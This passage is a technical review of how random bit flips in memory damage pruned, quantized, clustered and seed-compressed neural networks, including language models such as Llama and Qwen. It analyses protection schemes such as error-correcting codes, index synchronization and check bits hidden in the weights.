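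The fault rate here is a share of the surviving weights, so at the same rate the network with 80% of its weights pruned had only a fifth as many faults as the unpruned one. It still lost about as much accuracy (26 points compared with 28), so each fault did roughly five times as much damage. This matches the case in which pruning keeps all the critical bits, but the results vary so much that the match could be a coincidence.

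A stuck-at-zero fault changes a weight by exactly the weight's own size, so unlike a bit flip it can never create a huge value. The harmful flips whose direction Hong and colleagues recorded all changed a 0 to a 1, which a fault that forces bits to 0 cannot do. Stuck-at-zero faults are closer to additional random pruning without retraining. Tolerance of them is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of flips in exponent bits or the top bits of integers.

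### Findings that still conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear when results are compared on the same basis. The segmentation networks and the quantized networks from Chalmers generally suffered more damage per flip after pruning. This is compatible with earlier reports that pruned networks tolerate a higher p, because a pruned network stores fewer bits and so has fewer flips at the same p.

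The evidence at the same p is still mixed. The CaffeNet results suggest that pruning reduces the damage in most layers, but results for one of the quantized digit classifiers in the same study suggest that it increases the damage. In that classifier's two fully connected layers, the average loss per flip rose from slightly below zero to about 14% and 18%. An eightfold reduction in the number of weights would not offset a rise that large. Given the doubts about those measurements, the conflict may come from the experiment itself.

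The equal-size result is harder to reconcile with the others. Bacellar and colleagues found less damage per flip in sparse networks, but Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found more in pruned ones.

Both groups could be right, because they compared pruned networks with different alternatives. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared a pruned network with the large network it came from, and Bacellar and colleagues compared sparse networks with dense ones of the same size. A flip might do the least damage in a large dense network, the most in a small dense one, and an intermediate amount in a pruned one.

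In the width test of Hong and colleagues, large and small dense networks seemed to suffer similar damage per flip, which casts some doubt on that ordering. The damage may instead depend on the type of pruning. Removing whole filters leaves a small dense network, while removing individual weights leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Separating these effects would require pruning the same large network in both ways and comparing the results with a small dense network, using the same task, number format and bit error rates throughout.

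## Position masks, codebooks and seeds: when one bit controls many weights

Most of the pruning experiments flipped bits only in the surviving weights. A compressed file also holds shared data, which many weights depend on, such as the record of where each surviving weight belongs. Pruning can make a single weight more critical, but one flip in shared data can corrupt thousands or even millions of weights. But shared data often takes up little memory, so random flips may seldom hit it.

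### Two layouts for a pruned layer

The bitmask layout stores one bit for every original weight, 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 for a zero, along with a packed list of the nonzero values. To rebuild the layer, the decoder reads the mask from left to right, writing a zero at each 0 and the next value from the list at each 1.

For example, the weights 0, 7, 0, 6, 3, 0, 0, 5 have the mask 01011001 and the values 7, 6, 3, 5.

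| Flipped bit | Mask | Values | Rebuilt weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01011001 | 7, 6, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0, 6, 3, 0, 0, 5 |
| Lowest bit of the value 6 | 01011001 | 7, 7, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0, 7, 3, 0, 0, 5 |
| Second mask bit | 00011001 | 7, 6, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 7, 6, 0, 0, 3 |

The flip in a value changes one weight, while the flip in the mask changes all four nonzero weights. The unused 5 then becomes the first nonzero weight of the next eight, so the shift continues to the end of the layer. On average, a flip at a random place in the mask misplaces about half of the layer's values.

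The other common layout, compressed sparse rows, stores the same list of values and two more lists. One gives the number of nonzero weights in each row, and the other gives the column of each nonzero weight, often as the number of zeros since the previous nonzero weight in the row. Splitting the example into two rows of four gives row counts of 2 and 2 and gaps of 1, 1, 0 and 2.

If the first gap changes from 1 to 0, the first row becomes 7, 0, 6, 0 and the second row does not change. If the first row count changes from 2 to 1, the first row becomes 0, 7, 0, 0, the second becomes 0, 6, 3, 0, and the 5 moves to the third row. An error in a gap therefore stays within its row, while an error in a row count spreads to every later row.

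### Shared values in a codebook

Clustering, which the Chalmers study also used, reduces the storage needed for the weights' values. It sorts a layer's weights into groups of similar value, stores each group's average in a codebook, and replaces each weight with an index into that codebook.

With a codebook of four values, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, each weight needs a 2-bit index. Flipping the first bit of the index 01 gives 11, which changes one weight from −0.1 to 0.6. Flipping a bit in the stored value −0.1 changes every weight with index 01, possibly to a value far outside the range of the original weights.

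### Compressed networks in error-prone memory

In *MaxNVM*, Pentecost, Donato and colleagues (2019) wanted to fit whole image networks on one chip by storing them in dense non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. They considered resistive memory, which stores data as electrical resistance, and charge-trap transistors, which store it as trapped charge. Both can hold several bits in one cell. A three-bit cell uses eight closely spaced levels of resistance or charge, and the hardware misreads a level as its neighbour with a probability of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

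The researchers measured the levels of charge-trap cells on a test chip and took those of resistive cells from published data. They then simulated the faults in four pruned and clustered networks, using a modified version of Ares. A storage scheme passed if it raised the classification error by no more than the normal variation between repeated training runs, which was 0.05 to 1.02 percentage points depending on the network.

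| Network | Weights | Zeros | Bits per index | Clustered, zeros included | Compressed rows | Bitmask | Mask's share of bitmask layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 0.6 million | 89.9% | 4 | 316 KB | 84 KB | 107 KB | 71% |
| VGG12 | 7.9 million | 40.9% | 4 | 3.86 MB | 3.78 MB | 3.23 MB | 30% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 81.1% | 6 | 101 MB | 30.2 MB | 35.5 MB | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.6 million | 64.8% | 7 | 30.6 MB | 25.1 MB | 11.2 MB | 29% |

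The last column follows from the others. If a fraction s of the weights are zero and each index has b bits, the mask's share is 1 / (1 + (1 − s)b), so it grows as pruning removes more weights and clustering shortens the indices. Pentecost and colleagues give a maximum of 65% for any one layer. This is a little below the 71% calculated for LeNet5, perhaps because their layout pads the values to fill fixed-size groups.

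Compression made all four networks more vulnerable. The clustered weights were safe in three-bit cells when the zeros were left in place, but after the researchers removed the zeros, these cells were no longer safe for the whole file. In LeNet5, storing only the row counts in three-bit cells caused a pronounced loss of accuracy, even though only about one cell in the whole list was misread. Column positions were also fragile, and the bitmask was the most vulnerable structure.

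A smaller file could therefore need more memory cells. ResNet-50 took fewer bytes in compressed rows than with its zeros included, but it needed more cells because its nonzero values were then safe only at two bits per cell. Pentecost and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is puzzling because the version with zeros contains the same nonzero values, exposed to the same faults. They also give no fault results for the codebooks.

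### Keeping a position error from spreading

One remedy is to apply error correction only to the position data. The researchers added 24 parity bits to every 4 KB of row counts, an overhead of 0.07%. They also numbered the cell levels with a Gray code, in which neighbouring levels always differ by one bit. In ordinary binary, misreading level 3 (011) as level 4 (100) flips three bits, too many for a code that corrects only single-bit errors.

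In the simulations, this was enough to store the row counts in three-bit charge-trap cells without loss of accuracy. The safety margin is less certain, because Pentecost and colleagues put the probability of an uncorrectable double error at around 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low for independent faults at their stated rates. Even at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per cell, the probability that two given cells are both wrong is 10⁻¹⁰, and a 4 KB block in three-bit cells contains two or more faults about 0.6% of the time.

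For bitmasks, they proposed index synchronization. The memory stores a count of the nonzero values in each block of the layer, and after each block the decoder uses that count to find where the next block's values begin. In the eight-weight example, the damaged mask makes the decoder read three values, but the stored count is four, so the next block correctly starts with the fifth value. The first block remains wrong, but the error doesn't spread to later blocks. A wrong count would still shift all the later blocks, so the counts need safe storage.

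VGG16's mask fills about 46 million three-bit cells, so a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ causes about 460 faults. Without synchronization, these would scramble most of the network. If each synchronized block covers 1,024 positions, it holds about 190 nonzero values, and a fault misplaces roughly half of them. The 460 faults would then misplace about 45,000 of the 26 million nonzero weights, or 0.2%.

With synchronization, VGG16's mask could use three-bit cells, and the whole network needed 22% fewer cells, even with the added counts. Pentecost and colleagues also say synchronization needs less storage than error correction. That is doubtful if a block covers 1,024 positions, because a 10-bit count would then add about 1% to the mask, compared with 0.07% for the parity bits. The simpler decoder is a more convincing advantage.

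The best layout differed between networks. The table shows the final designs for charge-trap memory and, for comparison, the area of the best design in one-bit resistive cells.

| Network | Layout and protection | Most bits per cell | Capacity | Area | Area with one-bit resistive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG12 | Bitmask, unprotected | 2 | 4 MB | 0.35 mm² | 3.4 mm² |
| VGG16 | Compressed rows, error correction | 3 | 32 MB | 2.0 mm² | 19.2 mm² |
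| ResNet-50 | Bitmask, index synchronization | 2 | 12 MB | 1.0 mm² | 9.6 mm² |

Most of the saving in area comes from the charge-trap cells being smaller. With the same kind of resistive memory, storing more bits per cell reduced the area by a factor of about 3.2 on average. The researchers' headline figure of up to 29 times compares existing one-bit cells with a projected future version of resistive memory.

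### Masks in reliable cells, values in dense ones

Designers can also avoid error correction by storing the mask in cells that are less prone to errors. In *Energy-efficient Task Adaptation for NLP Edge Inference Leveraging Heterogeneous Memory Architectures*, Fu, Avaliani and Donato (2023) did this for a pruned version of ALBERT, a small language model used here to classify text. They put the masks in one-bit resistive cells and the nonzero values in two-bit cells, which are denser but more prone to errors.

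The masks take up 1.4 MB whatever the precision of the values, so their relative cost rises as the values get shorter.

| Bits per value | Values | Mask's share of stored bits | Extra cells compared with two-bit cells throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.13 MB | 11% | 11% |
| 16 | 5.57 MB | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 2.79 MB | 33% | 33% |

The two percentages match because moving a mask bit from a two-bit cell to a one-bit cell uses an extra half cell, which is also the average space a bit takes in two-bit cells. With 8-bit values, half of the cells hold mask bits. Protecting the mask with SECDED in two-bit cells would add only about 4% to the total, but it would require decoding hardware, which Fu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

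These shares may be too high for the model as described. The sizes imply that pruning left about a quarter of the weights, but the text gives an overall sparsity of 50%. With half the weights remaining, the mask would take 20% of the bits at 8-bit precision. The study also includes no fault-injection results, so the case for the split layout depends on the earlier evidence from MaxNVM.

### One scale factor for a whole layer

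Quantized networks contain shared data even without pruning. In affine quantization, a wrong scale factor should multiply all of a layer's sums by the same amount. Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, measured the effect on two image networks with 8-bit weights and one 8-bit scale factor per layer. They flipped the top bit of each layer's factor in turn and retested the network on photographs from 1,000 classes.

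In ResNet-18, more than half of these flips reduced accuracy from 72.2% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. In ResNet-50, 35% of them reduced accuracy to random guessing. The hardware divides each layer's sums by the scale factor so that they fit into 8 bits again. In one example, a flip changed the factor from 134 to 6, making the results about 22 times too large. Most of the results exceeded the 8-bit range and became its lowest or highest value. Flips in early layers did the most harm, while layers with a bypass connection, which carries the undamaged input past the layer, were less sensitive.

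Gongye and Fei also flipped every bit in the compiled file of a tiny digit classifier, one at a time, and ran each altered file on a commercial AI chip. About 15 of the 4,544 bits in the weights and biases (0.33%) caused severe harm when flipped, compared with 22% to 35% of the bits in the instructions for each layer, which contained the scale factors. Many of those instruction flips crashed the program or froze the chip instead of lowering the classifier's accuracy.

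They conclude that quantized networks are "very vulnerable" to bit flips. That is fair for an attacker who can choose the bit, but random flips rarely hit a scale factor. If ResNet-50 has about 50 scale factors, roughly 18 of its 200 million bits are critical in this way. At least one of those 18 bits flips in about 2% of damaged copies at p = 0.001, and in about 17% at p = 0.01.

In block floating point, each block of numbers shares one exponent, and each number keeps its own sign and fraction. Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues (2022) found in *GoldenEye* that single flips in the shared exponents harmed two image networks far more than flips in individual values. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* that exponent flips were the main cause of failures from faults in on-chip memory, while fraction flips rarely caused any.

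Zhang and colleagues designed checks for the whole chip that detect at least 98% of faults, add less than 2% to the hardware and slow the chip by 3.55% on average. They found that in arithmetic circuits, the top bits of the fractions need protection as well as the exponents.

### Weights generated from seeds

Seed-based compression replaces stored weights with instructions for generating them. SeedLM, a method for language models, divides the weights into blocks of eight. For each block it stores a 16-bit seed, three 4-bit coefficients and their shared 4-bit exponent, totaling 32 bits, or 4 bits per weight. A simple circuit generates pseudo-random numbers from the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The decoder arranges these numbers in three columns of eight, multiplies each column by its coefficient and adds the columns together to get the eight weights. To compress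 a block, the encoder tries all 65,535 possible seeds and keeps the one that most closely reproduces the original weights.

The eight weights in a SeedLM block therefore share every bit. At p = 0.001, about 3.1% of blocks contain a flip, so about 3.1% of the weights may be wrong, compared with 0.4% for ordinary 4-bit integers.

In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of one selected fault in several formats, using one matrix of 16.8 million weights in the language model Llama-3-8B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

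| Format | Selected fault | Weights changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized, 16 bits | Fraction bit of one weight | 1 | Up 0.01% |
| AWQ, 4-bit integers | Exponent bit of one scale factor | 70 | Up 0.06% |
| SeedLM | One seed bit | 8 | 6.90 to 6.91 |
| S-Quant | Simulated wrong block length | 7.31 million | 6.90 to 8.63 |
| Seed-Q | Simulated wrong block lengths | 16.77 million | 6.89 to 108.11 |

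In the AWQ version, 128 weights share each scale factor. Only 70 changed, presumably because the other 58 were stored as zero, which stays zero at any scale.

In SeedLM, a flipped seed bit appears to replace the block with an unrelated one. The reported error was 0.00097 of the matrix's overall magnitude. The square of this is about twice an average block's share of the matrix's squared magnitude, as expected if the original and replacement blocks are unrelated but similar in magnitude.

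Ren and colleagues propose Seed-Q, which, like S-Quant, gives different blocks different numbers of bits. If the decoder gets one block's length wrong, it starts reading the next block in the wrong place, and the error spreads as it does when a mask bit flips. Seed-Q's decoder calculates all the lengths from small tables and from other numbers already in the model, instead of reading a length stored with each block.

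Ren and colleagues produced the two figures in the millions by replacing all the blocks after a certain point with other blocks from the same matrix, rather than by decoding a file with one flipped bit. For S-Quant, they assumed an error halfway through the matrix. For Seed-Q, they used a simplified version of the method and altered one of the numbers that determine the block lengths, and the lengths first changed near the start. The different starting points explain much of the gap between the two results, and they caution that the test does not rank the methods. In the full version of Seed-Q, a flip in a seed damages only its own block.

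They nevertheless present the amplification as a security benefit, because severe damage is easier to notice. They did not test a detector, and without one, amplification only makes an accidental flip more harmful.

### Rarity against reach

When more weights share a value such as a scale factor, a random bit flip is less likely to hit that value but can change more weights if it does, and these effects largely cancel out. Suppose k weights, each b bits long, share a c-bit value. A random flip hits the shared value with probability c / (kb + c) and then changes up to k weights. The average number of weights changed through shared values is therefore close to c/b, however many weights share each one. This average is about 1 for an 8-bit scale factor with 8-bit weights, and about 4 for AWQ's 16-bit factors with 4-bit weights.

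The average does not show that a wrong scale factor changes all its weights by the same proportion, so their errors can add up. Flips in position data are worse still, because they can also affect weights that the flipped bit does not describe. Seed-Q's tables take up at most 0.005 bits per weight, or about one bit in 800. If every flip in them misaligned half of a matrix like the one tested, a random flip anywhere in the model would change about 10,000 weights on average through the tables, whereas a flip in an ordinary block changes at most eight.

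The next table compares the extra storage needed to protect only the shared data, assuming 16-bit codebook entries and SECDED, which adds 12.5% to the size of the data it covers.

| Shared data | Share of stored bits | Weights one flip can change | Extra memory for check bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer scale factors, ResNet-50 | 0.0002% | About 500,000 | Under 0.001% |
| Codebooks, VGG16 | 0.006% | About 25,000 | Under 0.001% |
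| Length tables, Seed-Q | 0.12% | Up to a whole matrix | 0.02% |
| Scale factors, AWQ | 3.0% | Up to 128 | 0.4% |
| Mask, ResNet-50 | 29% | Half a layer's values on average | 3.6% |
| Mask, VGG16 | 47% | Half a layer's values on average | 5.9% |
| Seeds, coefficients and exponents, SeedLM | 100% | 8 | 12.5% |

Protecting scale factors, codebooks and length tables adds so little storage that there is hardly any reason not to do it. Designers could store three copies and take a majority vote. For the 18 critical bits in ResNet-50's scale factors, this would cut the chance of a failure at p = 0.01 from 17% to about 0.5%, using 800 extra bits.

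Masks are harder to protect because they are large and a single remaining error can ruin a layer. VGG16's mask fills 2.2 million 64-bit words. At p = 0.00001, SECDED would still leave about 0.6 words on average with two or more flips. Index synchronization would confine those errors to their own blocks, so the two remedies work better together than alone.

Protection can also vary from weight to weight. Isik, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices*, simulated an analogue memory in which each cell stores a whole weight with some noise. With one cell per weight, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 10%. Storing the signs reliably and using a finer scale for small weights raised accuracy to 90.6%. Using extra cells for the 5,650 largest of the 11 million weights raised it further, to 94.4%.

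Isik and colleagues report a 16-fold saving over error-free storage of 32-bit weights, but they count only one cell per weight. Each weight also needs two reliably stored bits, one for the sign and one to mark small weights. These fill a second cell, so the saving is closer to eightfold.

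## Language models: rare severe failures and protection stored in the weights

Language models often have billions of weights, far more than most image networks. Models with 8-bit integer weights tolerate large numbers of random flips in most trials, but some damaged copies fail completely. A test that reports only averages can hide these failures.

Many of these tests report perplexity, which is calculated from the model's predictions of each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur the probabilities q₁ to q_N, its perplexity is

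(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/25 has a perplexity of 25, the same as a uniform guess among 25 tokens. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

### Twenty-six failures in 500 trials

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights and a normal perplexity of about 25. They ran 500 trials at p = 0.0003. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

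Only bits in the weights of the model's large matrices could flip. These weights and their scale factors take up 0.0794 GiB, which corresponds to about 85 million weights. Each trial therefore flipped about 85 million × 8 × 0.0003 = 204,000 bits, of which about 25,000 were top bits. The number of flips typically varied by only a few hundred between trials, so the failures must depend on which bits flipped.

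A mean describes such results poorly. If the other 499 trials all had a perplexity of 25, the worst one alone would raise the mean to 38, which looks like mild damage to every copy. Mean accuracy obscures failures even more. If 5.2% of copies (about one in 19) fell from 60% accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing on a four-option test, the mean would drop by only 1.8 points.

### Tracing a failure to one bit

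For some of the failed trials, Liu and Chen repeatedly narrowed down the set of flips, then injected the remaining flips one at a time into an intact model. Halving the set at each step would reduce 204,000 flips to one in 18 steps. In the trials they traced, a single flip was enough to reproduce the failure.

The responsible weights all multiplied the same input, channel 706. Its values reached about 6 in one early layer, while most other inputs stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A neuron multiplies each weight's error by that weight's input, so the same flip adds at least 30 times as much error to the neuron's output on this channel as on an ordinary one. Single flips in two larger models fit the same pattern. All three flips in the table hit the top bit of a weight in an early layer.

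| Model | Normal perplexity | After one flip | Rank of the affected input by peak size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.2 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

Whether a flipped bit causes a failure must depend on which neuron receives the error, as well as on the size of the input. Channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights in that layer, and at p = 0.0003 at least one of their top bits flips in 60% of trials, yet only 5.2% of trials failed. If each failure comes from a single critical bit, the failure rate implies about 180 critical bits among 680 million.

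### Larger models and a remedy

Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same p.

| Model | Flips per trial | Trials above a perplexity of 100 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.2 million | 5.2% | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

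Qwen2.5-7B failed 17 times as often as Qwen2.5-0.5B but had 18 times as many flips, so each flip was about as likely to ruin the larger model as the smaller one. Llama-2-7B had nearly as many flips as Qwen2.5-7B but failed only once. Larger outliers in Qwen may explain the difference, since the input behind the traced Qwen failure peaked at 141 and the one behind the Llama failure at 9.4. The fixed perplexity limit of 100 is also more lenient for better models, since it is 16 times the normal perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B but only four times that of OPT-125M.

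The remedy spreads each outlier over many inputs. It multiplies the inputs by a rotation matrix Q and the weights by its inverse, which leaves their product unchanged apart from rounding. For two inputs, the rotation turns (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Over 512 inputs, it turns a value of 6 into 512 values of about 0.27, close to the ordinary range. With the rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 trials, and the worst perplexity was 15.5. A general-purpose rotation designed for quantization worked equally well. These results support the outlier explanation more strongly than the few traced flips do.

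By contrast, a detection scheme that switches off damaged groups of 512 weights made every trial fail, a far worse result than ignoring the flips. At this p, an average of 1.2 bits flip in each group, so the scheme disabled much of the model.

None of these trials introduced errors into the scale factors. OPT-125M stores about 83,000 scale factors in FP32, so at p = 0.0003 about 25 of their top exponent bits would flip in each trial, and almost every copy would fail. The scale factors take up only 0.4% of the memory, so protecting them adds little overhead. The data that describe the rotation also need protection.

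### Number formats and multiple-choice tests

Ko and colleagues tested two Llama models with BF16 numbers on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions. Llama-3.1-8B began to lose accuracy at p = 10⁻¹⁰, and its accuracy had fallen to chance at 10⁻⁹. Llama-3.2-1B was only slightly more resistant to bit flips. In Liu and Chen's trials, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B stayed below a perplexity of 100 in 999 of 1,000 copies at p = 0.0003, which is 300,000 times the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B had fallen to chance.

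Part of that gap arises because Ko and colleagues flipped bits in the intermediate results as well as the weights. Llama-3.2-1B had 156 billion intermediate results and about 1 billion weights. If both kinds of flip do equal harm, exposing only the weights would raise the tolerable p about 150-fold. The remaining factor of about 2,000 probably comes from exponent bits. When the researchers flipped only top exponent bits, at an average of 1.5 per trial, the model did little better than guessing in 10 of 100 trials, so roughly one such flip in 14 ruined it.

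They compare this result with ResNet-50, which tolerated a p 100 to 1,000 times as high, and suggest that language models spread errors more readily. But the large number of exposed values could account for much of the difference.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) ranks number formats in language models by how well they recover from a flip, with integers first, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. The faults were in calculations, not stored weights. FP32 and BF16 have the same exponent field, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in a 16-bit number as in a 32-bit one. If each stored bit had the same probability p of flipping, that difference would disappear. With the language model Phi in FP16, flips in the top exponent bit cut accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 62.8%, compared with 80.5% to 92.9% for flips in other positions.

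Multiple-choice accuracy may understate the damage. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults, mostly into models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They assumed that error correction repairs single flips in memory, so they flipped two bits of one weight for each memory fault. Across all tasks, with faults in calculations included, scores fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Scores fell more on tasks that require the model to write text than on multiple-choice tests, where the model only scores the options it is given, because one wrong token in written text can affect all the tokens that follow.

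### Hiding check bits in less important weights

At much higher error rates, even integer models fail. *SANAI* reports accuracies of 24% to 26% for unprotected 8-bit language models at every rate tested from p = 1% up, on both ARC-Easy and MMLU, a four-option test covering many school and university subjects. The paper proposes storing error-correction data inside the model's own weights:

1. Rank the layers by fragility. For image networks, the program flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. For random flips in language models, it ranks layers by the size of their weights.
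2. Select the highest-ranked layers until they hold a chosen share of the weights, about 20% for small image networks and 40% for language models.
3. Divide these weights into groups of 12 and calculate 88 check bits for the top four bits of each group. The code can correct up to 12 errors in a group.
4. Write the check bits into the low-order bits of weights in the other layers, called carriers. A secret key scrambles them, so someone who copies the model without the key cannot repair it.
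5. When loading the model, read the check bits back and repair the top four bits of the protected weights. Their lower four bits stay damaged.

A carrier can hold up to five check bits. To store 00111 in a weight of 90 (01011010), for example, the program could replace it with 103 (01100111), the nearest integer that ends in those five bits. The paper describes the change to each carrier as at most one low-order step, which is true for one hidden bit but not for five.

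In the language models, each protected weight needs 4 × 88/48, or 7.3, check bits. With 40% of the weights protected, each carrier holds 4.9 check bits on average and keeps only about three of its own eight bits. Ko and colleagues note that models with 3- or 4-bit integers generally need special training or related techniques to stay accurate. Yet without flips, the language models' reported perplexity is the same to two decimals with and without the hidden check bits. This result is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

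### Results for ResNet-18 and the Llama models

The table shows the protected models' results, with perplexity or accuracy as marked.

| Model and test | No flips | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 6% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.1% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity | 13.7 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 7.95 | 7.95 | 7.95 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
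| Llama-2-13B, perplexity | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU accuracy | 62.4% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy accuracy | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 84.1% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU accuracy | 68.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 57.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ARC-Easy accuracy | 92.2% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 83.8% | not tested |

With protection, ResNet-18 still scored 93.1% at p = 12% but only 44.1% at 20%. Without it, accuracy had fallen to chance by p = 8%. The language model tests stopped at p = 8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already lost 10.9 points on MMLU at 6%, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that language models also stay within about one point of normal accuracy up to p = 12%.

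Larger models appear to withstand bit flips better, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers scaled the weights. Without protection, perplexity at p = 1% was about 950,000 for Llama-3.2-1B and 390 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used a single scale factor for each matrix in models below 7 billion weights and a separate one for each output in larger models, which gave the larger models narrower ranges.

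Each language-model result averages only three trials. At a failure rate of 5.2%, as in OPT-125M, a set of three trials would include no failures 85% of the time.

### The assumption that carriers stay free of errors

In the main tests of *SANAI*, bits flip only in the protected layers, while the carriers and the check bits in them stay free of errors. For ResNet-18, 81% of the weights therefore cannot flip, so p = 12% corrupts only 2.3% of the model's bits. A designer with that much reliable memory could instead use it to store the most fragile layers, and it would be useful to compare *SANAI* with that approach.

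The language-model results suggest how much this assumption matters. In the accuracy tests, some of the check bits spilled over into protected layers, where they could flip. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at p = 6%, which the researchers attribute to the spillover. Its perplexity, measured with error-free carriers, did not change.

They also tested ResNet-18 with flips in the carriers. At p = 12%, it scored 89.3% with protection and 10.8% without. The protected score is higher than the code should allow. Each group now has 136 exposed bits, of which 16 flip on average, but the code can correct only 12. About five in six groups should therefore have too many flips to correct, and the paper gives 9.4% as the share of errors the code can correct.

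### Selective correction in image networks

The idea of protecting only the important weights is older. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, injected about 2.1 million single flips into each of four versions of ResNet-18. They used the results to train a program that predicts which of the remaining bits are critical from features such as the layer and the bit's position. They then added check bits only to weights that contain a critical bit.

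With 8-bit weights, the check bits added 2.5% to the memory. The hardware also needs a map with one bit per weight to show which weights have check bits, and that added 12.5%. The total of 15% is 70% less than the 50% needed to give every weight its own code, but more than SECDED's 12.5%. The separate codes can correct more errors than SECDED because each covers only one weight. Traiola and colleagues assumed that the map had no errors. Selecting whole layers, as *SANAI* does, avoids such a map.

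### How much room compression leaves

Hidden check bits add no memory, but they use bits that compression could have removed. In the language models protected by *SANAI*, they fill about 37% of the stored bits. The space available for check bits also limits how much of the model the scheme can protect. If a share r of the weights is protected, the check bits need 7.3r bits per weight of the whole model, and the unprotected weights that carry them can supply 5(1 − r), so at most 41% of the weights can be protected. Protecting only the top three bits of each weight raises the limit to 48%, the figure the paper gives.

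Shorter weights leave much less room for check bits. The researchers estimate that with 8-bit weights, the check bits require about 13% of the model's bits and the carriers can provide 62%. With 4-bit weights, more layers become fragile, so the check bits require about 70%, but the carriers can provide only 18%, which is too little for the scheme to fit. Seed-based compression leaves even less room, because every stored bit helps determine a whole block of weights.

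Check bits outside the weights do not have this problem. Graphics processors already store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data. Ko and colleagues use them to protect only the approximate size of each number, by sorting numbers into a few ranges and calculating check bits for the range labels. If a flip moves a number into another range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. With this protection, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly normal accuracy up to p = 10⁻⁷, about 1,000 times the rate at which the unprotected model began to fail. With 4-bit integers, however, each label has at most one bit, so the replacement values are much cruder.

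A designer could also compress the model first and use the freed memory for ordinary check bits. Twelve 4-bit weights take up 48 bits, and adding 42 check bits from the same family of codes makes it possible to correct six errors among the resulting 90 bits. This uses 7.5 bits per weight, slightly less than an unprotected 8-bit model. If flips are independent and p = 1%, about one group in 28,000 has more than six errors, and the bit error rate after correction is about 0.000003, a hundredth of the rate in the OPT-125M trials. This method protects every weight and the check bits themselves without relying on error-free layers, but 4-bit rounding can reduce the model's accuracy.
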